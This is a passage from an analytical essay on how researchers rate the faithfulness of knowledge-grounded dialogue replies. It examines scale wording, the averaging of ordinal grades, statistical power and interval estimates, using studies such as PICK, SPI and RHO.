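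Word overlap shows the same reversal. The table gives F1 scores, without articles or the titles attached to the sentences.

| Reply | F1 with the sentence the system selected | F1 with the sentence about the song |
|---|---|---|
| KnowledGPT | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| SPI | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Measured against its own choice of sentence, the irrelevant reply beats the sensible one.

Xu and colleagues ask raters to check claims against the "dialogue context", which they define elsewhere as the conversation plus all the candidate sentences. Taken literally, this would count a claim as supported if any of about 60 sentences contained it. The definition matters for KnowledGPT because its language model receives several candidates. A rater who saw only the top-ranked sentence would mistake a fact from the second for a hallucination.

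The grades make it unlikely that raters judged replies against the sentence the human wizard clicked. On familiar topics, KnowledGPT's selected sentence matched the click only 28.0% of the time, and SPI's matched 36.2% of the time. If raters had used the clicked sentence alone, the 50 samples were typical, and every reply from a matching sentence got a 4, the other 72% of KnowledGPT's replies would still have needed to average 3.07 for its overall score to reach 3.33. That is implausibly high for replies about a different sentence. Raters probably used the selected sentence or something wider, so a reply like the one about the Motorama could have earned full marks.

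### Selected knowledge or correct knowledge

Judging faithfulness against the sentence the wizard clicked would be harsh, since several sentences may suit the same turn and a system shouldn't lose points for picking a different good one.

Judging against the selected sentence avoids this and usefully isolates whether the system added anything while writing. Nandwani and colleagues similarly told their raters that faithfulness depends only on the grounding document, not on the conversation, and that a reply can fail on relevance and still pass on faithfulness. The Motorama reply would pass under these instructions, although the group's formal definition also includes the conversation. The same standard is still in use. In *WinSyn* (2026), a method for testing question-answering systems, the instructions for an automatic judge define faithfulness as grounding in the retrieved evidence, not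 correctness against a reference answer.

Very bad replies can score high on this standard. In a demonstration for *Reason first, then respond* (2021), researchers gave a system the invented claim that companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks in arctic regions. The system then told a husky owner that the dogs make deliveries for companies such as Starbucks, which is false but faithful to the source.

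*Reason first, then respond* also reports word overlap on both standards for Wizard of Wikipedia. Its main system's replies had an F1 of 76.4% with the sentence the system had produced as its own knowledge, but only 29.2% with the clicked one. In another version, the researchers could adjust how strongly replies relied on the system's own sentence. Raising this setting from its lowest to its highest value increased F1 with the system's sentence from 37.9% to 66.8%, but F1 with the clicked sentence only from 22.4% to 27.2%. Most of the apparent gain in faithfulness therefore came from replies copying the system's own sentence more closely.

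Measures with the same name can use different standards. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) defines Knowledge F1 as overlap with the knowledge that the human speaker used. When Wilie and colleagues applied PICK to KnowledGPT, they computed Knowledge F1 from the retrieved knowledge instead. With one way of generating replies, PICK raised this score from 46.7% to 70.4% but barely changed overlap with the human reply, which went from 20.5% to 21.3%. The standard can also change which system looks best. On automatic scores, one of the models that Dinan and colleagues built did best when the systems had to find their own knowledge, and another did best when they received the clicked sentence.

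One remedy is to give every system the same knowledge sentence, as in the Google study, so that any difference in faithfulness comes from the writing alone. Xu and colleagues did this for some of their automatic scores, but their human evaluation let each system select its own knowledge and relied on the relevance question to catch bad choices. Answers to that question can show that SPI chose better more often, but not how many of KnowledGPT's high faithfulness grades went to replies about the wrong subject, because the published figures report the two qualities separately.

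*Multi-Stage Prompting for Knowledgeable Dialogue Generation* combines such grades by giving each piece of knowledge the lower of its relevance and correctness grades, on the grounds that neither quality can make up for a lack of the other. The effect is clearest for a baseline that retrieved sentences from a database. The researchers gave every sentence a 4 for correctness because everything in the database was correct, but on one dataset the baseline's relevance averaged only 2.79, and so did its combined score. If a rater gave the Motorama reply a 4 for support and a 1 for relevance, its combined score would be 1.

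## A four-point scale with a description for each point

Google's scale had descriptions only for its endpoints, 1 and 5. When Wilie and colleagues evaluated PICK, they wrote a description for each point of a four-point scale, so raters didn't have to guess what a 3 meant. But the descriptions mix support with other qualities, which makes the grades harder to interpret.

### The design and the scores

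PICK chooses among a model's candidate replies by adding Knowledge F1 to an automatic relevance score. The researchers tried this with GPT-2 and T5, using ten candidates per turn, and compared PICK's choices with each model's own top-ranked replies. Both models received the sentence the human wizard had clicked.

The human evaluation used 100 random samples from the Wizard of Wikipedia test set with new topics. Three raters came from the basic level of the crowdsourcing company Appen, which is open to all contributors, and three from its level for experienced contributors only. The published scores are averages over the raters. The last column of the table gives Knowledge F1 for the whole test set with new topics.

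| Replies | Faithfulness, 1 to 4 | Relevance, 1 to 4 | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.26 | 1.48 | 64.5% |
| GPT-2 with PICK | 2.49 | 1.86 | 78.2% |
| T5 | 2.51 | 1.87 | 82.7% |
| T5 with PICK | 2.56 | 2.01 | 84.8% |
| Human | 2.64 | 2.09 | – |

PICK significantly improved both relevance and faithfulness for GPT-2 (p < 0.05). For T5, it significantly improved only relevance, and the 0.05 gain in faithfulness could easily be due to chance. Wilie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that PICK made both models' replies more faithful.

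### The four options

Raters answered the question "How faithful is the response?" by choosing one of four descriptions. The numbers below are based on the assumption that raters saw the options in order from low to high.

1. The reply has content that can be checked, but it is "not supported by the knowledge document at all".
2. The reply has "no verifiable knowledge content".
3. The reply is "partly supported or partly conveys the information in the knowledge document".
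4. The reply is "mostly supported and mostly conveys the information in the knowledge document".

The second option is out of place because it describes a reply that makes no claims to support, such as "Great song!", while the others describe how much support a reply has. "Great song!" gets a 2, although it contains no hallucination. The album reply from the Elvis example gets a 3 because it is partly supported, even though part of it is invented. A system could therefore raise its faithfulness score by replacing small talk with partly invented claims.

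The order makes sense as a measure of how well a reply uses the passage, since giving no information is better than giving false information but worse than giving some correct information. Wilie and colleagues' scale doesn't measure hallucination, but they describe it as running from low to high quality, which fits this reading.

Researchers can test whether an option lies between its neighbours. *When middle really means 'top' or 'bottom'* (2016) tested this on a personality questionnaire with middle options such as "Unsure", using a statistical model that does not assume the options' order. In many cases, the middle option did not function as an intermediate answer. The same test on the PICK ratings could show whether raters treated "no verifiable knowledge content" as a step between the first and third options.

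The top option has a different problem. It says "mostly", so a fully supported reply and a reply with one invented detail both get a 4. The relevance scale is odder. Its third option calls the reply "relevant" and its top option uses the weaker "mostly relevant", although the top option adds that the reply addresses the conversation thoroughly.

Survey researchers call expressions such as "not at all" and "completely" fixed reference points, because they leave little doubt about where an answer belongs. In *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, DeCastellarnau (2017) drew on 88 publications on scale design and found evidence that fixed reference points improve the quality of answers, and that without them different people use the same scale differently. The PICK scale has a fixed reference point at the bottom ("at all") but none at the top.

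### "With his family"

The third fault is that the word "conveys" makes completeness part of the faithfulness grade. The third option joins its two conditions with "or", so a reply that is fully supported but leaves something out can fit that option.

The instructions to raters include an example of a reply that is partly supported or partly conveyed. The grounding knowledge is that Presley was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and moved to Memphis, Tennessee, with his family at the age of 13. The reply repeats all of this except "with his family". According to the instructions, the knowledge supports the reply, but the reply does not fully convey the move.

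This is stricter than the scale. The reply leaves out three of the passage's 20 words, so it "mostly conveys" the information in the ordinary sense and should get a 4. Suppose another reply said Presley moved to Memphis with his family and their dog. A rater could give that reply a 4 because it conveys the whole passage and is mostly supported, even though the dog is invented. It would then score higher than the first reply, which contains no hallucination.

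The scale can barely separate the three replies about Sun Records. The human reply is fully faithful but omits what Sam Phillips wanted, so a rater who follows the Memphis example gives it a 3. The album reply also gets a 3, because of the year. The producer reply, which wrongly calls Presley a producer, gets a 3 too, or a 4 from a rater who notices only how much of the passage it repeats.

Counting completeness also favours copying. In another conversation, a user is told that the first football game took place in 1869 and asks who the teams were. The knowledge sentence gives the date, the two college teams and the origin of the rules. PICK selected a GPT-2 reply that copied the whole sentence. Wilie and colleagues list this as an error because a shorter candidate naming only the teams was better. Yet on their faithfulness scale, the copied sentence should get a 4 and the short answer a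 3. The relevance question may correct for this, but the faithfulness score would still favour the copied reply.

This matters for the main result because Knowledge F1, which PICK uses to select replies, has the same bias. The four sets of machine replies rank in the same order on Knowledge F1 as on human-rated faithfulness, and the larger gain on one measure goes with the larger gain on the other. The faithfulness grades cannot show whether GPT-2's replies contained fewer inventions after selection or only conveyed more of the passage.

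The mere presence of the worked example may also have influenced raters. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found that anchors, meaning numbers or texts that people see before they judge, significantly shifted ratings of chatbot replies. The effect was stronger when participants rated two qualities at once. The PICK raters saw an example that showed the second-highest faithfulness option as the correct answer, then answered questions about faithfulness, relevance and how much they liked the reply in the same job.

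A simple remedy is to grade completeness separately. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), people rated an answer's completeness on a labelled scale from "complete" to "missing all" and explained their choice. GPT-4 then converted the label and explanation to a score out of 100, deducting at least 40 points for a missing major facet. Under that scheme, a response that omits "with his family" could lose a few points for completeness and none for faithfulness.

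### What 2.5 and 2.64 can mean

An average of 2.5 is halfway between "no verifiable knowledge content" and "partly supported", and no reply can be halfway between those. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) explain in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* that an average assumes the steps of a scale are equal, which nothing guarantees for ordered labels. They add that averages often work well in practice, especially if the labels are about equally spaced. That defence is hard to apply to PICK, where the step from 1 to 2 replaces false or unsupported claims with no claims, and the step from 2 to 3 brings in claims with some support.

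The most puzzling figure is the average of 2.64 for human replies, which is well below 3 and only 0.08 above the average for T5 with PICK.

The replies partly explain this average, since many of them contain small talk or unsupported content. But the scale alone could produce the same average. If 64% of the human replies were accurate but incomplete and got a 3, and the other 36% were small talk and got a 2, the average would be 2.64 without a single unsupported claim. The average would also be about 2.64 if about 55% of the replies got a 4 and the rest got a 1, but then nearly half the replies would have no support at all.

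Wilie and colleagues also publish a chart of how often raters chose each option, which is more useful than the average. But the chart cannot show whether a rater gave a 3 because the response invented something or because it left something out.

Careless rating is another possible cause. Random answers on a four-point scale average 2.5, and all five faithfulness averages are within 0.24 of that. The raters cannot all have been guessing, because the relevance averages are much lower and GPT-2's gains were significant. But some careless answers would pull every average towards 2.5 and shrink the differences between systems. The study reports no measure of agreement between raters. It also doesn't report separate averages for the basic and experienced raters, which could have served as a check.

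The relevance grades suggest that strictness played a part too. Human replies averaged 2.09, barely above "somewhat relevant", though people had written them as the next turn in a real conversation. The Memphis example may have encouraged strict grading. In it, the user asks for a favourite Elvis song, and the reply is graded only "somewhat relevant" because it ignores the question.

### Five points and no wording

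A more recent evaluation, *AquiLLM* (Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026), tested a system that searches a research group's documents and has a language model answer questions from what it finds. Raters graded faithfulness from 1 to 5, with no description for any of the five points.

The raters were five astronomers from a single research group who had used AquiLLM for about a year. They assembled 31 documents, including survey documentation and their own published and unpublished work, and agreed on reference answers to ten questions. Each astronomer then asked the system every question up to three times and graded its answers. Removing incomplete submissions left 141 responses, 140 of them with a rating. The average rating was 3.80, with a standard deviation of 1.24. Four factual questions averaged 4.17, while three that required comparisons averaged 2.97.

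Boscoe and colleagues defend using numbers without descriptions by pointing to the astronomers' "shared, group-level understanding" of faithfulness, developed over their year with the system. They also list the missing descriptions as a limitation. The defence has some merit, since five colleagues who discuss the same data every week probably understand faithfulness more similarly than six strangers on Appen.

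But the study could not test whether the astronomers shared that understanding. The system wrote a new response for each astronomer, so no two grades applied to the same text. The researchers could only measure how widely the grades for each question varied. About 78% of grades were within one point of the question's average, but for two of the comparison questions only 43% and 46% were. Either the system's answers to those questions varied more, or the astronomers disagreed about how to grade them.

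The published definitions show how members of the group might have understood faithfulness differently. The abstract defines it as the absence of unsupported claims "or omissions". The evaluation criteria mention fabrication and unsupported inference but not omissions, and the discussion reports that participants generally trusted accurate answers even when they were incomplete. An astronomer could justify giving a correct but partial answer a 3 or a 5. Another response identified the right trend but gave the wrong value for scatter and left out important conditions, and the form gave no guidance on how much to lower the score for those faults.

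The study required a written comment with each grade. The researchers used these comments to identify six kinds of failure. In one example, a response reported a 2.4-fold gap between two models where the source supported 1.2-fold. PICK's raters had a description for every grade, but they only selected a grade and wrote no comment. A comment such as "omits the family" would have distinguished an incomplete reply from a false one.

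The evidence mostly favours labelling every point, as PICK does. In DeCastellarnau's review, the majority of studies found that this made answers more reliable, though a few found the opposite. Labels can also change how many people choose the top option. *Designing questionnaires* reports a healthcare survey that asked the same questions with a scale from 0 to 10 and with labelled options. When asked whether they would return, 73% of respondents chose the best of four labels and 67% chose 10. On a question about nurses with only three labels, 80% chose the best label, but only 48% chose 10. A broad label at the top therefore groups together answers that a finer scale would separate, and "mostly supported" is broad enough that it may do the same.

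### Agree, neutral, disagree

Nandwani and colleagues used only three options when they compared their method of writing replies, which favours words that the document makes more likely, with a standard one. They took 50 conversations from each of two datasets. Six colleagues, four of them experts in dialogue research, judged the replies, with three people assigned to each dataset. For faithfulness, which they judged from the document alone, the options were:

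- **Agree** if they could infer the complete reply from the document.
- **Neutral** if it was hard to decide.
- **Disagree** if they could not infer a major portion of the reply.

The word "complete" gives the top option a fixed standard, which PICK's top option lacks. It applies to the reply, not the document, so a reply isn't marked down for leaving out information from the document. But no option fits a reply with one small, obvious invention, because the reply isn't completely supported, the unsupported portion isn't major, and the decision isn't hard.

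Raters were also to choose "neutral" when a user made small talk and the system replied in kind, although that decision was not difficult. On the grammar question, "neutral" was a real middle grade, for replies that had a major problem but were still understandable.

The instructions also cover replies that only report a lack of information. In one example, a user asks about having let their car insurance lapse during active military duty, and the standard system answers that it found no relevant information, although the document contains a procedure for this case. Under the instructions, raters mark such a reply "disagree" if the document has the information and "agree" if it does not. This rule is sensible because the reply makes a claim about the document that raters can check. PICK's raters had no such rule and might have chosen "no verifiable knowledge content".

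| Reply | Wilie and colleagues | Nandwani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported, omits a detail | 3, following the Memphis example | Agree |
| Complete, with one small invention | 4 | No clear option |
| Small talk in answer to small talk | 2 | Neutral |
| Wholly unsupported claims | 1 | Disagree |

The researchers reported the share of "agree" answers instead of averaging the three options. With their method, that share rose by 15% on both datasets. Reporting the share avoids having to assign a value to "neutral", but it counts small talk as a failure along with invented facts. They made the same choice when they tested automatic measures on the BEGIN collection, where they merged the separate category for generic replies with the replies that were not fully supported.

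Agreement was 0.63 for faithfulness and 0.88 for grammar on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance in a similar way to Krippendorff's alpha. The wording of "neutral" may have lowered agreement on faithfulness, since people differ in what they find hard to decide.

Research on opinion surveys gives some reason to worry about such options. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, asked follow-up questions of people who had chosen "neither/nor". The vast majority had no opinion, and reclassifying their answers as "don't know" significantly changed the results. But Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024), in *Neither agree nor disagree*, found that a neutral option made scales somewhat more reliable and that most people seemed to use it properly, though a minority used it to avoid answering. RAND's *Should Survey Likert Scales Include Neutral Response Categories?* (2024), which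 reports a randomized experiment with teachers, also supports offering a neutral option on new scales.

These findings do not transfer easily to ratings of support, because the middle of the scale means something different. Opinions range between two opposites with a neutral point in the middle, while support ranges from none to full, with partial support in the middle. Raters also need a way to report that they are unsure, but a separate "cannot tell" option would let them do so without replacing a middle grade.

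DeCastellarnau cites evidence that people tend to agree with whatever they are asked, and that options naming the quality itself, such as "good" and "bad", give better data than agreement options. This tendency would raise the share of "agree" answers for both systems, though trained colleagues with written criteria are probably less prone to it than survey respondents.

### How many points?

A four-point scale is defensible for faithfulness. One study in DeCastellarnau's review found that four-point scales improved reliability for qualities that run from none to a maximum, while two, three or five points worked better for qualities with opposite poles. But *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* used a questionnaire on flourishing and found the lowest reliability with four points (0.64 to 0.67) and the highest with eleven (0.72 to 0.82). Its respondents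 were describing their own lives, and people may find it easier to make fine distinctions about those than about a stranger's sentence.

Scale design also affects the scores that language models give. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. They changed one feature at a time, such as the number of points or the use of negative numbers, and placed each score in the bottom, middle or top third of its scale. About 20% of the texts moved to a different third. Giving the models detailed criteria did not reduce this, but the criteria explained which aspects of a text to consider, not what each number meant.

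Roitero and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to the work of faithfulness raters. Crowd workers searched the web for evidence and judged whether 180 statements by politicians were true, using scales with 3, 6 or 101 levels. Ten people judged each statement on each scale, making 5,400 judgments in total. The number of levels did not affect the quality of the judgments. Agreement among workers was low, but their combined answers matched those of professional fact-checkers well once the researchers merged neighbouring levels. Merging would not work as well for PICK, because combining the second option with the first or third would group small talk with wholly unsupported or partly supported claims, respectively.

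## What an average rating hides

Most of these studies average each system's grades, although the steps between grades may not be equal. Such data are **ordinal**, meaning that the grades have an order but no fixed distances between them. **Interval** data, such as temperatures in Celsius, have equal steps. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would carry the same information as 1 to 5. But the averages would be different, and sometimes a different system would win.

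### Two averages and the replies behind them

On familiar topics, Xu and colleagues' system SPI averaged 3.66 for faithfulness and its rival KnowledGPT averaged 3.33. Xu and colleagues did not publish how many replies got each grade, so the distributions below are hypothetical. In them, a reply's three raters always agree, and a reply counts as flawed if it gets less than a 4.

SPI has a better average rating than KnowledGPT but could still have a higher share of flawed replies. SPI's average is 0.34 short of the maximum. If every flawed SPI reply got a 3, each lost one point, so 34% of the replies were flawed. KnowledGPT's average is 0.67 short. If every flawed KnowledGPT reply got a 1, each lost three points, so only about 22% (0.67/3) were flawed.

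The same averages also fit the opposite case, in which SPI's flawed replies all got a 1 and KnowledGPT's all got a 3. About 11% of SPI's replies would then be wholly unsupported, while two-thirds of KnowledGPT's would have some flaw but none would be wholly unsupported.

| Hypothetical case | Rated 1 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Average | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, SPI | 0% | 34% | 66% | 3.66 | 34% |
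| First case, KnowledGPT | 22% | 0% | 78% | 3.33 | 22% |
| Opposite case, SPI | 11% | 0% | 89% | 3.66 | 11% |
| Opposite case, KnowledGPT | 0% | 67% | 33% | 3.33 | 67% |

These are extremes, and a simple formula covers everything in between:

share of flawed replies = (4 − average) / average points lost per flawed reply

SPI could have more flawed replies than KnowledGPT only if KnowledGPT's flawed replies lost about twice as many points each (0.67/0.34 = 1.97). That is a large difference for two systems trained on the same conversations, so SPI probably produced fewer flawed replies. The reverse is still possible, because a system that often picks the wrong subject could get more 1s than one that only adds small details.

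In the first case, KnowledGPT is better for a user who can't accept any unsupported claim, and SPI is better for one who mainly wants to avoid complete inventions. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, argue that comparing averages is meaningful only if one system has no more ratings than the other at or below each point of the scale. SPI has fewer ratings of 1 (0% against 22%) but more ratings of 3 or below (34% against 22%), so neither system meets this condition.

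Renumbering the grades while keeping them in order can reverse the averages if and only if the condition fails. If the grades 1 and 4 keep their values but a 3 counts as less than about 2.03, KnowledGPT has the higher average in the first case.

### What averaging assumes about preferences

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, analyze average ratings using economists' theory of choice under uncertainty. They treat a system as a lottery over replies, and a grade as the rater's estimate of a reply's utility, meaning how good the rater finds the reply. Under this model, ranking systems by average grade matches the rater's preferences only if several assumptions hold.

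Averaging ratings treats them as interval data, which assumes that the steps of the scale are equal, and nobody can verify that. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales made this assumption, and only one justified it.

Even when the steps between grades are equal, average grades can rank two systems in the wrong order, because grades round utilities. Suppose a rater's utilities run from 0 to 4 and the rater rounds up to the next whole number. System A's replies all have a utility of 2.1, so each gets a 3. Half of System B's replies have a utility of 2.0 and get a 2, and the other half have a utility of 3.0 and get a 3. The rater values B's replies more on average (2.5 against 2.1), but A has the higher average grade (3.0 against 2.5). This reversal can happen only if the average utilities are less than one step apart. The published average grades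 for SPI and KnowledGPT differ by a third of a step.

Preferences must also satisfy the independence axiom. If a rater prefers system A to system B, mixing the same share of a third system's output into both must not change that preference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of offensive text. If a small amount makes any system unusable, a rater who preferred A may become indifferent once both produce some. The same could apply to hallucinations where one invented fact in a hundred replies is unacceptable.

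Finally, averaging assumes that raters share the same endpoints. If one rater uses only the bottom of the scale and another only the top, averaging their ratings gives their opinions unequal weight. The assumption is more reasonable for faithfulness than for storytelling, as long as the scale's endpoints are explicitly labeled as full support and no support.

The same paper tests an alternative on stories written by people and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3. Ninety crowdworkers each read stories written for five prompts. They rated the stories from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that one system was a better writer than another. Earlier research suggested that each larger model should beat the next smaller one, that people should beat the smallest model, and that people and the largest model should tie. The direct estimates matched all five expectations, but the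 average ratings matched only two and put the largest model 0.39 points above the human writers.

This is weaker evidence against averages than it looks. Two of the missing results were differences of 0.32 and 0.24 points in the expected direction, but they were not statistically significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reject a lack of data as the explanation because, they report, their tests could almost certainly detect differences of that size. But a difference of 0.32 should have been significant in a test that sensitive.

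### A model for ordered grades

Researchers can also analyse grades without assuming equal steps. The most common way is the **cumulative model**, which Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain in a tutorial for psychologists. It assumes that a rater has a continuous impression of how faithful a reply is, and that cutpoints divide these impressions into grades. Four grades need three cutpoints, *τ*₁, *τ*₂ and *τ*₃. If impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then:

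P(grade ≤ *k*) = Φ(*τ*ₖ − *β*)

P(grade = *k*) = Φ(*τ*ₖ − *β*) − Φ(*τ*ₖ₋₁ − *β*)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. *β* is how far a system's replies lie above those of a baseline system, whose *β* is 0. The second term is 0 for the lowest grade, and the first term is 1 for the highest grade.

Suppose KnowledGPT's grades were 5% ones, 10% twos, 32% threes and 53% fours, for an average of 3.33. The cumulative shares are 5%, 15% and 47%, so the cutpoints are −1.64, −1.04 and −0.08. The steps are unequal, since the range of impressions that earns a 2 is about 0.6 wide and the range for a 3 is nearly 1.0. Setting *β* to 0.54 for SPI then gives its published average of 3.66.

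| Grade | KnowledGPT (*β* = 0) | SPI (*β* = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 32.0% | 21.2% |
| 4 | 53.0% | 73.1% |

These distributions are hypothetical too. With real grades, software estimates the cutpoints and *β* together.

*β* moves all of the impressions by the same amount, so the better system always has fewer ratings at or below each point on the scale. Like an average, this version of the model cannot describe the first hypothetical case, in which SPI had fewer 1s but more flawed replies. Schnuerch and colleagues recommend checking whether a single shift is adequate by comparing four models: no difference, a single shift, one distribution better throughout, and no restriction.

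The model also assumes that the grades measure a single quality, which is doubtful for the PICK scale.

### Statistical power

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, measured how much power researchers lose by treating grades as equally spaced. They fitted cumulative models to existing ratings of machine-written text and used the results to simulate new experiments comparing two systems. Each experiment had 50, 100 or 500 items per system and 3 or 10 ratings per item. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between neighbouring cutpoints to the full distance. They ran 100 experiments for each combination and analysed the grades with both a cumulative model and a linear model, which assumes equal spacing.

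The cumulative model detected the difference more often in every setting. It had about as much power with 50 items as the linear model had with 100. Its advantage was largest for small differences and highly variable ratings, and it nearly disappeared when the ratings varied very little.

Howcroft and Rieser also estimated typical differences from real data, and 9 of 12 were smaller than three-quarters of the distance between cutpoints. A study with 100 items and three ratings each would need the cumulative model to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, unless the ratings had low variance.

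The simulation somewhat favours the cumulative model, because a model of the same kind generated the data. It also included no pairs of equally good systems, so it doesn't show how often either analysis would find a difference where none exists. The warning about sample size holds whichever analysis is better.

The SPI evaluation had 50 samples per test set and three ratings each, which matches the smallest design in the simulation. Samples this small are common. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a language-processing conference and found that 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer. Larger samples tended to give smaller estimated differences. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, since a small study reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be large.

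As systems improve, their outputs differ less, so more ratings are needed to detect a difference between their averages. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites an estimate that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale for machine translation takes 10,000 perfect judgments.

### The case for the average

Averages are easy to understand and reflect how serious a flaw is. The t-test can compare them without normally distributed grades if the sample is large enough, because averages of many independent grades are approximately normal. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* found in a simulation that tests such as the t-test worked well on non-normal ratings and lost only a little power compared with continuous measurements. It suggests making samples about 25% larger to compensate.

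In practice, the two approaches often agree. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why raters label texts differently, analysed the same ratings with linear and cumulative models under several settings. Estimates from any two versions correlated above 0.91. OnlineStatBook, a statistics textbook, says real data are extremely unlikely to lead to a wrong conclusion and that reversals come from contrived examples.

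Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, applied linear and cumulative models to real ratings of two films. The two models found strong differences between the films in opposite directions, and the cumulative model fitted the ratings much better.

The defence is weakest when most ratings are at one end of the scale. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) justifies its linear models partly by showing that few of its ratings were at the extremes. Faithfulness ratings often don't meet this condition. For example, an average of 3.66 out of 4 is possible only if at least 66% of the ratings are 4s.

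Cumulative models can also have trouble when many ratings fall at both ends of the scale. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) reports that an ordinal model was unstable on such data from a three-point scale. The model gave similar differences but inflated standard errors, so the paper used a linear model.

A t-test on average grades is a reasonable first analysis, especially if a cumulative ordinal model gives the same result, but it can't show how many replies were flawed.

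### Reporting the share of flawed replies

The simplest figure to report alongside the average is the share of flawed replies. A reply counts as flawed if at least two of its three raters score it below 4, the top of the scale. With *x* flawed replies out of *n*, the share is *p* = *x*/*n*.

The usual 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), but it works poorly for small samples. If none of 50 replies is flawed, the interval has no width, as if the system could never make a mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated yes/no results and found that even with 100 items, these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

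(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 50 replies, it gives the following results.

| Flawed replies out of 50 | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 11 | 22% | 13% to 35% |
| 17 | 34% | 22% to 48% |

The last two rows correspond to the first hypothetical case, and their intervals overlap widely. If the two sets of replies are independent, researchers would need about 220 replies from each system to detect a difference between 22% and 34% with 80% power.

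The share of ratings at the top point can also show differences that an average hides, as it did for dodecaDialogue and the controlled version of T5 in the Google studies. But it does not distinguish a small slip from a complete invention, and it is only as strict as the wording of the top point.

Publishing the number of replies at each grade avoids the first drawback, because readers can then calculate the average and any share they need. Researchers can also report a share alongside a cumulative model, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does for labels that describe concepts inside a language model. Raters gave machine-written labels one of the top two grades 79% of the time, against 63% for human-written ones. In the cumulative model, the odds of a higher grade were 2.38 times as high for machine-written labels as for human-written ones, with a 95% interval from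 1.23 to 4.01.

### Three ratings of one reply

Ratings of the same reply are not independent, so 150 ratings of 50 replies are worth fewer than 150 separate observations. When each reply has three ratings and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of observations is roughly:

150 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

This gives 150 if the ratings are unrelated, 75 if *ρ* is 0.5 and 50 if raters always agree. High agreement is good for the quality of the ratings, but it means extra raters add little information about the system.

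Whether a t-test counts ratings or replies can decide whether a result is significant. In the first hypothetical case, treating the grades as 150 independent ratings per system gives *p* ≈ 0.003. If the raters always agree, the correct number is 50 observations per system, and the same averages give *p* ≈ 0.09. Xu and colleagues do not report which their t-test counted.

The easiest solution is to average the three ratings of each reply first. If both systems replied to the same conversations, researchers can then subtract one system's average from the other's for each conversation and test the 50 differences. Subtracting also removes the effect of conversations that are hard for both systems.

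A cumulative model can instead include a separate term for each item and each rater. In the formula, *β* becomes *β* + *u* + *v*, where *u* is how favourably people generally rate that item and *v* is how lenient the rater is. Howcroft and Rieser used such terms and also let the difference between systems vary by item and by rater.

Including terms for individual raters in a statistical model matters most when a study compares groups of raters. *Who and What?* repeated an earlier analysis of how raters' backgrounds affect the scores they give. When the model had terms only for items, it estimated that non-binary raters gave scores 0.23 points lower, with a standard error of 0.06 and *p* = 0.0001. Adding a term for each rater left the estimate almost unchanged but raised the standard error to 0.21 and *p* to 0.29. When a study compares systems, a rater's leniency largely cancels out if the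 same person grades both systems' replies, but not if different people grade each system.

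## Labelling replies as supported or hallucinated

Instead of grading replies on a scale, raters can label each one as supported or unsupported. The result is then the share of unsupported replies, which an average score hides, and nobody has to assume that the steps of a scale are equal. But raters still need to know what counts as unsupported, and researchers have defined it differently.

### Four labels for RHO

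Ji and colleagues' RHO study used OpenDialKG, a set of conversations grounded in a few facts from a knowledge graph. The graph stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, one entry links the film *The Ref* to Judy Davis through the relation "starred actors". RHO feeds these facts into the language model BART, generates several candidate replies and keeps the one from which a second model can best trace its way back to the facts. The researchers compared RHO with GPT-2 and BART, each followed by Neural Path Hunter (NPH), which replaces doubtful names in a finished reply with names from the graph.

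The study used a sample of 100 replies per system. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each reply was faithful or hallucinated and, if hallucinated, whether the hallucination was intrinsic, extrinsic or both.

| System | Faithful | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with NPH | 72.67% | 8.67% | 18.00% | 0.67% |
| BART with NPH | 75.00% | 9.33% | 15.33% | 0.33% |
| RHO without the selection step | 80.67% | 7.67% | 10.67% | 1.00% |
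| RHO | 81.67% | 7.67% | 10.00% | 0.67% |

These percentages are shares of 300 separate judgments, not of 100 majority decisions. For example, 72.67% is 218 out of 300, while any share of 100 replies would be a whole-number percentage. A reply that two of the three workers judged faithful therefore counts as two-thirds faithful.

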